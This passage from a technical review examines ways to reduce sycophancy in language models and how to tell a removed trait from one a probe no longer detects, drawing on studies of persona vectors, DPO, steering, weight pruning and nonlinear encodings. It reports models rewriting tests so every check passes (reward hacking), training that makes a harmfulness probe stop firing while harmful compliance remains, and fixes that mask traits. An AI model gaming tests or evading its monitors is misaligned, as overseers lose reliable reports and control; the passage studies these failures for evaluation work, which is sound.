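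The Stanford experiment is a student report on one model, one trait and one task, and it does not show a hidden trait. How the student extracted the vector is unclear, because the main text describes an average over the reply's tokens and the appendix describes the last token alone. Measuring at the last token of the prompt would have been more informative, because only the weights can cause a difference there.

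### Adding the projection to the reward

If the projection rose because the reward did not include it, adding it might lower both the projection and the judge's score. When the student added it, the projection fell by 2.76, or 1.2 standard deviations, but the judge's score did not fall significantly. The student concluded that the model had learned to lower the projection without becoming less sycophantic.

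The scales of the two penalties explain much of this. Lowering the projection by one standard deviation raised the reward as much as lowering the judge's score from 100 to 0, and the projection could fall without limit. The text accounted for about 2.01 of the projection's fall, and that part added roughly 0.9 to the reward. The fall in the judge's score added about 0.02. The student weighted both penalties at 1 and tried no other ratio, so a better balance might have lowered both measures. The report's appendix also gives the combined reward without its correctness term. If the student ran that version, the missing term would help explain why accuracy barely moved.

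The other 0.75 of the fall came from the change in the weights. The student suggests that the model changed its own processing to help lower its projection on the probe, but the reward can't have favored that directly. During training, the student computed the projection with the adapter switched off, so the original model read each reply and the trained model's own activations never entered the reward. The projection penalty was in effect a second output penalty, with a different grader. The weights probably shifted as a by-product of learning to write text that would produce a lower projection in the original model.

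The experiment therefore shows that a persona vector can be a poor grader of text, at least when the penalty is this strong. It doesn't test a penalty on a model's own activations.

### When direction and behavior moved together

In *From Rebound to Remedy* (earlier titled *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*), Wu and Tang (2026) found that reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, rose together with the model's activations along a direction meant to track it. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on programming problems and let the models rewrite the function that tested their solutions.

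At first, the models rewrote the tests but left in checks that their own code failed. From about step 10 to 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always passed. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time on held-out problems, and Llama 78.9%.

Wu and Tang extracted a "shortcut" direction by difference of means from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one pair, one sentence described closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the other described fixing the underlying problem. The average projection onto this direction rose with the hacking rate and stayed flat in runs where the models couldn't edit the tests. The direction distinguished hacking from other replies with an AUROC of 0.97, while control directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored 0.51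 to 0.57. Directions extracted again after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, so the original was still a fair measure.

This is good evidence that a direction can track behavior during reinforcement learning. It does not contradict the Stanford result, because the reward in these runs favored hacking, so the model gained nothing by making its hacks look innocent. In separate runs, Wu and Tang penalized replies that Claude 4.5 Haiku judged to be hacks, which cut hacking to 31.6% in Phi-4-mini and 23.6% in Llama. Readings of the shortcut direction from those runs would be the proper comparison to the Stanford experiment, but Wu and Tang report readings only for runs without a penalty.

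They also put the projection into the reward and got better results than the Stanford student. Their penalty applied only to replies that projected above the group's average, so replies already below it gained no reward by going lower. In the more successful version, the penalty removed a fraction of the reward, and hacking fell to 24.9% and 15.1%. Subtracting a penalty, as the student did, left hacking at 64.8% and 47.8%, worse than with the judge alone. They report taking the projection at the last token of the prompt, which is puzzling because every reply in a group would have the same value there and none could be above average.

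### The precedent from toxicity

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) is an influential precedent for the idea that text-based training can leave a behavior's internal mechanism in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model even then, less toxic. Each training pair contained a toxic continuation, marked as rejected, and a non-toxic one, marked as chosen. On 1,199 prompts known to elicit toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

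They traced the change to the model's multilayer perceptrons. Leaving out constants, the output of one of these is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the residual stream. Neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to $x$, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream when it responds. The function $\sigma$ lets positive inputs through and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. To find toxic neurons, the team trained a probe for toxicity and looked for values that pointed in the same direction. Several of those values made swear words and insults more likely.

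DPO barely altered these neurons. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. But many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream, so it matched the toxic neurons' keys less well and activated them less. To undo this, the team multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10. Toxicity returned to 0.458, with no loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

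Multiplying a toxic neuron's key by 10 strengthens its response without enlarging the region in which it responds, although Lee and colleagues describe the edit as enlarging that region. They define the region as where the neuron's output is positive, which happens when $x \cdot k_i$ is above zero. The edit turns a match of 0.2 into 2 and leaves a negative match negative. For it to work, the toxic neurons must still have been responding weakly after DPO, so training had turned them down more than it had bypassed them. A tenfold boost would probably make GPT-2 more toxic even without DPO, so the return to 0.458 is better evidence that the toxic neurons still worked than that DPO had acted mainly through them.

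Later work found that most of DPO's effect came from outside the most toxic neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the average activations those neurons had after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

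The rest of the effect came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from the toxicity direction, and the others moved toward it. Some of the reduction came from neurons that push against toxicity becoming more active. When the team copied over only the neurons that had moved away, toxicity fell further than it did under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in the other two models. This confirms that those neurons can produce the effect, but a good result was likely because the selection left out every neuron that had moved toward toxicity.

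Yang, Sondej and colleagues still describe the harmful capability as thinly masked, because small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring it back. They infer this from how thinly DPO spread its changes. Lee and colleagues suspect that the spread comes from the usual penalty for differing too much from the starting model. The Stanford experiment also used such a penalty, so a sycophancy fix might also consist of many small changes. If so, a probe for one direction or an audit of a few neurons could miss most of those changes.

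### Tests on sycophancy fixes

The closest equivalent for sycophancy is a single-author preprint, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026). Pandey used DPO to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT to correct users who state a false answer to a trivia question. The 1,000 training pairs included as many users who were right as users who were wrong, so the models couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. Pandey also trained control models on the same prompts with the chosen and rejected labels assigned at random.

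Sycophantic agreement fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. A probe trained on prompts from right and wrong users, then tested on plain true and false statements, hardly changed:

| Model | AUROC before | After anti-sycophancy DPO | After control DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

Pandey takes this and related results as evidence that such training masks the mechanism of sycophancy without removing it. But the probe detects whether a claim is false, not whether the model tends to agree. Even a well-fixed model has to represent whether a claim is false, so we would expect these results whether training removed the mechanism or only masked it. The Gemma result is also less informative than it looks, because the probe was weak at the layer tested, while the same kind of probe had scored 0.83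 at a later layer.

Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B come from the same pretrained weights, but Llama-3.3 had newer post-training. Its rate of sycophantic agreement was 3.5%, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1. In each model, Pandey removed the residual-stream direction that separates wrong users from right ones. Agreement with wrong users rose by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1 and by 27 in Llama-3.3.

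Pandey again describes this as masking, but it could equally be a sign of real improvement. When removing the signal for "the user is wrong" makes a model agree more, the model was using that signal to disagree. The newer model seems to rely on it more than the older one did, as it should after a good fix. Even without the signal, the newer model agreed with wrong users only about 30% of the time, compared with about 50% for the older one, so the newer post-training had probably changed something else too. Meta changed its post-training as a whole, so these differences can't be credited to a particular sycophancy fix.

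In a third pair of models, this mechanism stayed stable even though sycophancy more than tripled. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained by DPO for general helpfulness, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as its parent. Pandey ranked attention heads by how differently they responded to right and wrong users, and separately by how differently they responded to true and false statements. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.846 in Mistral and 0.848 in Zephyr, so this measure can't show whether a fix has removed sycophancy.

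Fel and colleagues also measured a sycophancy direction before and after a fix, but their fix penalized reliance on that direction rather than sycophantic text. A closer equivalent of the toxicity study would train a model against a judge, identify the components whose activity changed, and restore them in the trained model to see whether sycophancy returns. It would also need to make the same edit in the original model, because an edit that makes any model agree more can't show that the fix had been holding sycophancy back. Pandey, for example, raised Gemma-2-2B's sycophancy from 28% to 81% by silencing 13 attention heads, even though there was no anti-sycophancy training to undo.

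## Fixes that act on activations or weights

Penalizing sycophantic text does not control how the model changes internally to avoid writing it. Developers can instead intervene on the activations or weights that seem to produce sycophancy. They can do this while the model is in use, during training, or by editing a finished model. The timing determines what remains of the trait when the intervention stops.

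### Steering and capping at run time

Run-time steering subtracts a sycophancy direction from the residual stream as the model answers, changing an activation $h$ to $h - \alpha \hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the unit direction and $\alpha$ the strength. However well this works, it only suppresses sycophancy, because the weights don't change and turning steering off restores the original model exactly. A lower projection onto $\hat v$ at the steered layer is also uninformative, since the subtraction reduces it by $\alpha$ whatever the model was about to write.

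A constant push treats every reply alike. Activation capping acts only when the projection rises above a ceiling $\tau$:

$$h' = h - \max\big(0,\ \langle h, \hat v\rangle - \tau\big)\,\hat v$$

Suppose plain replies project to 1 and sycophantic ones to 3. Subtracting 2 moves them to −1 and 1, which may put the plain replies outside the range the model is used to. A cap at 1 moves the sycophantic replies to 1 and leaves the plain ones alone. But a cap can't separate warranted from unwarranted agreement if both project to 3, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found the two almost indistinguishable in the early layers. Capping leaves the weights unchanged, so it too suppresses the trait without removing it.

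For sycophancy, the most important side effect is that the model agrees less with users who are right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found that this loss can be large under one prompt and small under another. Steering along a different direction might also reduce the loss. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar et al., 2026) compared ready-made vectors for critical roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, with contrastive activation addition (CAA), the standard method of steering along a direction computed from sycophantic and honest replies. According to the paper's conference abstract, the role vectors kept the models accurate when the user was correct, but CAA did not.

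The paper's own factual check doesn't give that claim enough support. On 16 target facts, the skeptic and judge vectors introduced no errors, but neither did CAA. The sample is small, and an AI graded it post hoc. *Playing Devil's Advocate* doesn't test general ability, and it warns that a low cosine similarity between the role vectors and the CAA direction doesn't show that they work through different mechanisms.

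Steering against sycophancy can badly damage general ability. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, steered two open models at the last token of the prompt, using the average difference in activations between prompts with a user's wrong suggestion and the same prompts without it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of giving way to the user fell only from 57.4% to 55.0%, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 62.4% to 21.6%. In Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA accuracy fell less, from 39.6% to 36.2%, but the rate of giving way also barely fell, from 51.3% to 50.3%. The method was fairly crude. It steered only one token, and the team chose the layer and strength that most favored the right answer over the user's, without considering other abilities. More careful steering could therefore do better on both measures.

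### Preventative steering

Preventative steering pushes activations toward sycophancy during training and stops before release. A numerical example helps explain why this fix can work.

Suppose a model's tendency to agree with users has a score of 1, and the training examples contain enough flattery that a score of 4 would fit them best. Ordinary fine-tuning starts with an error of 3 and changes the weights until the model scores 4 by itself. In preventative steering, the developer adds the sycophancy direction to the activations on every training example, with just enough strength to raise the score by 3. The steered model already scores 4, so there is no error in agreement for training to reduce by changing the weights that determine it. Training can still change the weights for everything else the examples teach. After training, the developer stops adding the direction, and the score returns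 to 1.

If the push adds 5 instead, the steered model scores 6, and training lowers the model's own score to −1 to compensate. The method could therefore leave a model less sycophantic than it started, though a push that strong may also distort what the model learns from the rest of the data.

Unlike run-time steering, steering during training affects the weights users get by changing how training updates them. A well-matched push prevents new sycophancy but doesn't remove any that the starting model had. It also protects only against the behavior its direction captures. If the direction captures caving on facts but the examples contain exaggerated praise, training can still teach the model to exaggerate praise.

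### Penalties that use a probe

A developer can also include a measurement of the activations in the training objective. *A Few Bad Neurons* summarizes an early attempt by Papadatos and Freedman in 2024. They trained a linear probe to detect sycophancy in the activations of a reward model, the separate model that scores replies in preference training, and used the probe's output to adjust the reward. They then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the best adjusted score, a method called best-of-N sampling. This measurably reduced sycophantic outputs in several open models.

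Best-of-N sampling chooses among replies the language model already writes, without changing the model's weights. The probe scored these replies without using the activations of the model that wrote them. The experiment showed that activations can help grade sycophancy, but it could not show that a model had changed. There is some disagreement over how well the method worked, since Fel and colleagues cite it among approaches that have had little success with sycophancy.

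Fel and colleagues' own penalty is computed from the activations of the model being trained. They work at Goodfire, which develops interpretability methods, so the company is reporting on its own technique, though it has published code. They studied the case where ordinary DPO makes OLMo 3 more sycophantic even though hardly any of its training pairs look sycophantic, which their own judge model confirmed.

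Their penalty targets how far the model's preference between two replies relies on sycophancy. At a chosen layer, let $z$ be the activation, $v$ the unit sycophancy direction and $s(z)$ the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favors the chosen reply over the rejected one. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb E\big[\nu(z,v)^2\big], \qquad \nu(z,v) = \langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle\,\langle z, v\rangle$$

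The gradient factor $\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle$ is the change in the margin per unit of movement along $v$. The input factor $\langle z, v\rangle$ is the projection of the activation $z$ onto $v$. Their product estimates how much of the current margin comes from sycophancy. The estimate is exact if $s$ is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, because deleting the part of $z$ along $v$ then changes the margin by that product.

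In the toy layer from the start of this report, the first number tracks pressure from the user. If the activation is (3, 2), the direction is (1, 0) and the weights are (1, 1), then the gradient factor is 1 and the input factor is 3, so $\nu$ is 3 and its square is 9. If training changes the weights to (0, 1), the answer no longer uses the first number and the penalty disappears. But the penalty would also disappear if training changed the earlier layers so that the first number was always 0, which would erase the concept from the layer. On the bird photographs, this version of the penalty did erase the background when the researchers kept updating the direction. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone which of the two happened to sycophancy.

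### The OLMo results

The test of sycophancy was again whether a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice exam question after a challenge. The researchers found the direction by contrasting scripted replies that gave in, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake," with scripted replies that stood firm. Steering along this direction moved the switching rate anywhere from 0% to 90%, whereas a random direction lowered it only to 43%. This is good evidence that the direction affects whether the model switches its answer, as the researchers intended.

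With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 was about as sycophantic after DPO as after SFT. It kept nearly all of DPO's gains on six general benchmarks and fitted the preference data about as well as the model trained without a penalty. The result held whether the researchers fixed the direction at the start or recomputed it during training. Sycophancy didn't return over this training run even with the fixed direction, which might have let the model relearn the trait along another direction, as in their two-layer linear model.

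The penalty also worked in the same pipeline on OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 32 billion, with the best values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1. The evidence from the largest model is the least certain because ordinary DPO raised its sycophancy less, leaving a smaller increase to prevent.

Other fixes did worse than the penalty on the 7-billion-parameter model. Filtering out the 30,000 pairs that best matched the sycophancy direction reduced switching only slightly. Reward shaping changes the reward for each example. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behavior during training so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. Both methods reduced sycophancy only by giving up some of what DPO was meant to teach, and lowering the learning rate led to much the same trade-off. Preventative steering along the sycophancy direction worked best of these fixes.

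Fel and colleagues suspect that filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting work only when the data contain some visible sycophancy, and these pairs have almost none. That lack should also make preventative steering less effective, at least if it works by supplying what the examples would otherwise teach. Preventative steering still helped, and they suggest this is because both it and their penalty strongly redirect the training updates away from the sycophancy direction.

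Under that explanation, other reliance penalties are unlikely to succeed too, and two of them did fail. One replaces the sycophancy part of an activation with that of another example, and the other adds noise along the sycophancy direction. Both had worked on the bird photographs. The successful penalty may therefore have worked as much because of the size and direction of its updates as because of how well it measures reliance.

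### Lower reliance with the concept still readable

The probe results come from a single run with $\lambda = 0.3$. The researchers built the direction from the SFT model's own behavior in 4,706 conversations. The model gave up a correct answer in 2,217 of them. They measured the direction at layer 17 of 32 and recomputed it every ten training steps. After training, the original direction detected sycophancy slightly less well, but a refitted probe still detected it perfectly.

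The refitted probe shows that the penalty did not erase sycophancy from the layer. The switching rate stayed near its earlier level, so the concept is unlikely to have only moved to another direction that still drove the answers. Most likely, the model still encodes the concept, but DPO did not teach it to rely on it more. The preference data also seems to have been separable from the trait. The average difference between chosen and rejected replies had a cosine similarity of less than 0.1 with the original sycophancy direction, so the model could still learn the preferences while the penalty blocked that direction.

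But the refitted probe's test was easy. The test set was 96 pairs of scripted replies, with five templates for giving in and five for standing firm, and the probe read the tokens before the answer letter, which included phrases like "Sorry, my previous answer was incorrect" or "I disagree." Any model that understands apologies would represent the difference. A perfect score shows that the model can still recognize caving in text, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model is still inclined to cave. The small drop in the original probe's score is more informative, because the text was the same at every checkpoint and only the weights could have caused the drop.

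In another experiment, the researchers looked for where the fix was by copying blocks of layers from the penalized model into the model trained with ordinary DPO. Copying five adjacent blocks ending at about layer 17 transferred up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, and the resulting model stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary DPO on the general benchmarks. Copying a single block transferred at most 20% of the reduction, and single blocks after the penalized layer transferred none.

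This is causal evidence that the fix is in the weights. The earlier layers must have changed what they pass on, because most of the later layers in the hybrids came from the sycophantic model. This complicates the simplest explanation, that the later layers stop using the sycophancy direction. They may still respond to a sycophancy signal if they receive one. A direct test would be to steer the penalized model along its refitted direction and compare the effect with that of the same steering in the ordinary DPO model, but the paper reports no such comparison.

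It also doesn't report whether the penalized model accepts a correction when the user is right. The monitoring run drew its direction from conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, so changing that answer was always a mistake. A model that had come to resist correction would do very well on such a test. The benchmarks wouldn't reveal this either, because they don't measure how a model responds to correction.

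### Tuning selected neurons

Weight fixes change a model that has already been trained. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on the inputs to several multilayer perceptrons in Gemma-2, then trained a linear probe on the resulting features to predict sycophancy. They mapped the probe's weights back into the model's activation space to score each neuron. They then selected about 3% of the neurons, froze everything else, and trained the model on replies that don't adopt the user's false belief. To limit damage, they added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

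The table shows how often the models preferred the sycophantic answer on three sets of questions, in percent.

| Questions | Gemma-2-2B before | Gemma-2-2B after | Gemma-2-9B before | Gemma-2-9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91.3 | 50.0 | 98.6 | 83.4 |
| Philosophy | 90.4 | 50.2 | 98.7 | 60.8 |
| Politics | 50.2 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 86.1 |

The paper's text reports a reduction on all three, but its tables show that sycophancy on political questions rose in both models. Acceptance of delusional statements also rose, from 2.90 to 3.30 in the smaller model and from 3.00 to 3.43 in the larger, on a scale where higher is worse. On the same benchmark suite, however, both models became less likely to mirror the user's position.

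These mixed results look more like a change in which kinds of sycophancy the models show than a general reduction. The scores near 50% are also hard to interpret, because a model might score 50% either by ignoring the user's view or by losing the ability to choose sensibly. The paper gives no results on general ability that could separate the two. According to the paper, training so few neurons can easily go too far and make a model lose what it had learned.

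The study also doesn't show whether selecting these particular neurons mattered. A version that chose neurons with a probe on ordinary activations, without the autoencoder, did better on some tests and worse on others. The study had no control that trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons, so the improvement might come from the corrective examples alone.

### Removing a thousand weights

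Shapira and colleagues made a much smaller edit with a better control. They set 1,000 weights to zero in each of their two models, about one in ten million of those eligible. To choose them, they estimated how much removing each weight $w$ would change the loss $\ell$ on a reply:

$$\Delta(w) = -\,w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

The loss is high when the model assigns the reply a low probability. If a weight is 0.5 and the loss's derivative with respect to it is −2, removing the weight should raise the loss by about 1. The researchers wanted to raise the loss on sycophantic replies, so they averaged this estimate over 512 examples in which the model gave in to a user, and ranked the weights by it. To protect other abilities, they excluded weights whose removal would most disturb ordinary factual answers and instruction following.

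The table compares the Llama-3.1-8B result with those from steering and from a system prompt to consider whether the user's claim is correct before agreeing. The first three rows show how often the model gave in to the user (lower is better), and the last two show accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Original | 1,000 weights removed | Steering | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of pressure as in the selection examples | 57.4 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 21.8 |
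| Pushback after the model's answer | 84.7 | 48.6 | 83.2 | 25.1 |
| User gives a reason for the wrong answer | 89.7 | 55.4 | 85.3 | 79.2 |
| TriviaQA | 62.4 | 61.6 | 21.6 | 37.2 |
| MMLU, a general exam | 57.0 | 57.7 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Removing the weights reduced sycophancy moderately, including under kinds of pressure absent from the selection examples. The prompt worked better on some tests, but the model lost much of its accuracy elsewhere. The prompt also transferred poorly between models, lowering Qwen's sycophancy rate only from 51.3% to 48.3%, while removing weights lowered it to 29.4%. Removing weights modestly reduced Qwen's MMLU accuracy, from 67.9% to 64.3%.

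Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network left sycophancy almost unchanged, so the chosen weights do contribute to the behavior. But without the chosen weights, Llama still gave in more than a third of the time, which means much of the mechanism must lie elsewhere or still work without them.

The edit did not consistently reduce other kinds of sycophancy. Llama's average score for overly positive feedback was 49.4% before the edit and 49.9% after, and Qwen's rose from 42.2% to 47.9%. On ELEPHANT's open-ended questions, Llama's average for social sycophancy fell from 93.7% to 92.7%. A developer who tested only factual disputes would see a real improvement from the change in weights and might wrongly assume that it covered flattery too.

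### The cost to legitimate updating

A user who corrects a model is sometimes right, and the model should then change its answer. Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is this same process taken too far, where the model gives the user's claim more weight than the evidence justifies. If so, a fix that weakens the process will also make the model less responsive to good information.

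Their pruned models fit this prediction. The researchers measured each answer's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other answers, before and after someone asserted that the answer was correct. The table gives the average increase. They tested correct claims on questions the model had first answered wrongly, and false claims on questions it had first answered correctly.

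| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| False, from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Correct, from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| False, from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

In Llama, removing the weights cut the influence of users' false claims by 35% and of their correct claims by 50%, so the fix reduced useful behavior more than harmful behavior. It was somewhat more selective in Qwen, where it cut the influence of false claims by 42% and of correct ones by 30%. In both models, claims from textbooks, experts and other reliable sources also lost influence, although the researchers had selected the weights using only pressure from users.

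The pruned models could still work out the meaning of arbitrary labels from a few examples about as well as before, so pruning had not caused a general loss of the ability to learn from a prompt. The selected weights also point to a more specific link between deferring to a user and accepting a claim from another source. When the team repeated the selection with reliable sources in place of users, 30% of the chosen weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched the original selection. Weights chosen for factual recall matched only about 1%. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave matches of 70% and 85%, so the two behaviors share some of the weights they rely on, but not all.

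Larger models show a similar pattern in their outputs. In tests that mixed correct and incorrect suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus looks far better on sycophancy alone, but it also adopted suggestions from a more credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

Comparisons between models can mislead because one model may be more confident in its first answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore also measured how each model changed under prompts meant to reduce sycophancy and, for the open models, under steering. The fixes that most reduced deference to users also tended to reduce acceptance of reliable sources, with correlations of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones. The prompts mentioned only the user, so the models applied the instruction more broadly than its wording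 required.

Whether a lost update is a defect depends on the evidence the user offered. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the evidence available at the time, since a model isn't told in advance whether the user is right. A bare "I believe the answer is B" is weak evidence even when B is correct, so a model with good grounds for answering A may reasonably keep that answer. Ignoring a textbook is harder to defend, as is no longer agreeing with a user who states a fact the model has already learned.

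The trade-off may be avoidable. The two sets of weights overlapped by only about a third, so a fix might be able to target deference to users more precisely. Training pairs can also include users who are right, as Pandey's did. To find out whether such a fix works, developers would have to test it on both valid corrections and false claims, and vary how much evidence the user gives for each.

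## Telling a removed trait from one the probe no longer sees

After a fix, a low sycophancy reading from a probe could mean that the trait is gone or that the probe no longer detects it. Libon and colleagues (2026) found the second outcome with harmful requests in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They trained language models to lower the score of a harmfulness probe that stayed the same throughout. The probe penalty fell to zero, meaning the probe no longer flagged anything, but harmful compliance, measured separately on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40.

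A low probe reading may reflect only the uniform shift in activations described earlier. That shift can push every reply below the probe's threshold while leaving the two groups as far apart as before. AUROC would not change, because it depends only on how the replies rank, so an evaluator should report it along with the share of replies that cross the old threshold.

If AUROC has fallen too, the fix may have re-encoded the concept along another direction or erased it from the layer. It may also have made the encoding nonlinear, so that the concept is still present but no weighted sum of the activation's numbers can detect it. If the model's answers still depend on this nonlinear encoding, the fix has masked the trait, as re-encoding along another direction would.

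### Two groups with the same average

Two numbers are enough to illustrate nonlinear encoding. Suppose a layer computes $a$ and $b$ for each reply. The number $a$ is 2 for factual questions and −2 for opinion questions. The number $b$ equals $a$ when the reply is sycophantic and $-a$ when it is honest.

| Reply | $a$ | $b$ | $a \times b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic, factual question | 2 | 2 | 4 |
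| Sycophantic, opinion question | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Honest, factual question | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Honest, opinion question | −2 | 2 | −4 |

Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no persona vector. A trained linear probe can't separate the groups either. With weights $u$ and $v$, the sycophantic replies score $\pm 2(u+v)$ and the honest ones $\pm 2(u-v)$. Both pairs are symmetric around zero, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any weights.

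The groups differ only in how $a$ and $b$ vary together. Their covariance is +4 in sycophantic replies and −4 in honest ones, and the product $ab$ separates the groups perfectly. A later layer can recover the distinction without computing an exact product, because four ordinary neurons can compute $|a+b| - |a-b|$, which is 4 for both sycophantic replies and −4 for both honest ones. The concept then lies along a direction again, and the rest of the network can use it like any other concept.

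Researchers can create this situation by trying to erase a concept. *LEACE* (2023) gives a method for making the smallest edit to the activations $X$ that leaves them uncorrelated with a concept $Z$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X', Z) = 0$$

For a concept with two values, such as sycophantic and honest, this means giving both groups the same average. *MANCE* (2026) points out that the groups' covariances can still differ and that a nonlinear probe can exploit the difference. It adds a step that removes some of this difference, then looks for nonlinear structure that remains.

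After linear erasure, a linear probe's failure may be no evidence that the trait is gone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a fully trained logistic probe then gives every example in the fitting data the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 by construction. This guarantee doesn't automatically extend to new data. If a developer fixes sycophancy by linear erasure and a linear probe then finds nothing in the same examples, the result only confirms that the erasure was done correctly.

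### The five monitoring levels

Goodfire's *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* sorts these cases using five levels of monitoring. Each level lets the evaluator change more of the original probe than the one before. The last two columns of the table show which conclusions a result at each level supports.

| Level | What reads the concept | If it works on the fixed model | If it fails |
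|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The old probe, unchanged | The old direction still separates the groups | The encoding has changed, but the concept may still be there |
| L2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is still linearly readable; if L1 failed, it was re-encoded | No direction the probe could find separates the groups at this layer |
| L3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer still carries the concept; if L2 failed, the encoding is nonlinear | The layer has probably lost the concept, if the probe is strong enough |
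| L4 | A new probe at another layer | The concept is available elsewhere in the model | Erasure is likelier, especially if later layers fail too |
| L5 | A different model that reads the prompt or reply | The text contains the concept | The text has no sign of it that this model can detect |

Success at any of the first four levels is possible whether the fix is good or useless, because a model can carry information without using it.

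L4 needs care with transformers. If a probe fails at one layer and works two layers later, the concept may have passed through in nonlinear form. But attention can also bring it in from other tokens, which the probe may not have covered. A nonlinear probe at the original layer helps distinguish these explanations.

L5 does not measure the inside of the fixed model. It includes a judge's grades of replies for sycophancy and the original model's activations when it reads the fixed model's replies. The Stanford student's combined penalty relied on the second method, so the much lower projection there reflected the text of the replies.

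### A background that linear probes missed

Goodfire's experiment with bird photographs is a real case of nonlinear encoding. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2, a pretrained image model, and kept training the whole network. They then tested whether probes could distinguish land from water backgrounds in new images. The old direction scored an AUROC of 0.44, and a refitted linear probe scored 0.59. A nonlinear probe at the same layer stayed above 0.98.

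An evaluator who stopped at L2 would have concluded that the background was almost gone, but both linear probes worked again within two layers. At layer 9, the averages for land and water had become equal, while their covariances still had different directions, as in the example with $a$ and $b$.

This result comes from an erasure method the team used for comparison. Their own penalties on reliance, applied at the same layer, left the old probe's AUROC between 0.98 and 1.0. At the last layer, however, some of the penalties lowered the performance of both the old probe and the refitted nonlinear probe, and under one of them the average activations for land and water merged within each class of bird. Only a small classifier came after that layer, and the nonlinear probe was more powerful than that classifier, so the probe's failure is good evidence that the classifier had no background information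 left to use.

To see how a nonlinear encoding develops, the team built a small network with six useful inputs and one unwanted input. They erased the unwanted input's direction partway through the network and continued training. In one version, they erased the same direction throughout. The network rebuilt a linear encoding of the input in another direction within 100 steps, and a new linear probe read it perfectly. In the other version, every 20 steps the team found the new direction and erased it. After several hundred steps, linear probes explained only 12% to 27% of the unwanted input's variation, while a nonlinear probe explained about 95%.

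The network still used the unwanted input. The best possible accuracy was 60.8% without that input and 79.2% with it. The repeatedly erased network scored about 79% just after a fresh erasure, so the erasure had removed nothing the network needed. These figures held across five training runs, but it is less certain how frequent the erasures must be to produce a nonlinear encoding. In a related experiment with a single run, only intervals of 10 steps or fewer produced one, while erasing every 20 steps led back to a linear encoding.

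The network could use the encoding only because it had a nonlinear layer after the erasure. When the team removed that layer, a nonlinear probe could still detect the unwanted input, but the network's accuracy fell to chance. A probe can therefore give the same result whether the network uses a concept fully or not at all.

A model seems most likely to encode a concept nonlinearly when a fix keeps erasing the concept's linear direction during training. Most sycophancy fixes, such as filtering data, rewarding different text or changing a system prompt, don't specifically discourage a linear encoding, so an evaluator has less reason to expect a nonlinear one after them. Running an extra, nonlinear probe to check is still worthwhile.

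### How training can spoil its own probe

Old probes can also fail when training uses their scores, and the way it uses them matters a great deal. Let $s_\theta(y)$ be the probe's score for reply $y$ when a model with weights $\theta$ reads it. If training lowers the average score over the model's own replies, the gradient has two parts:

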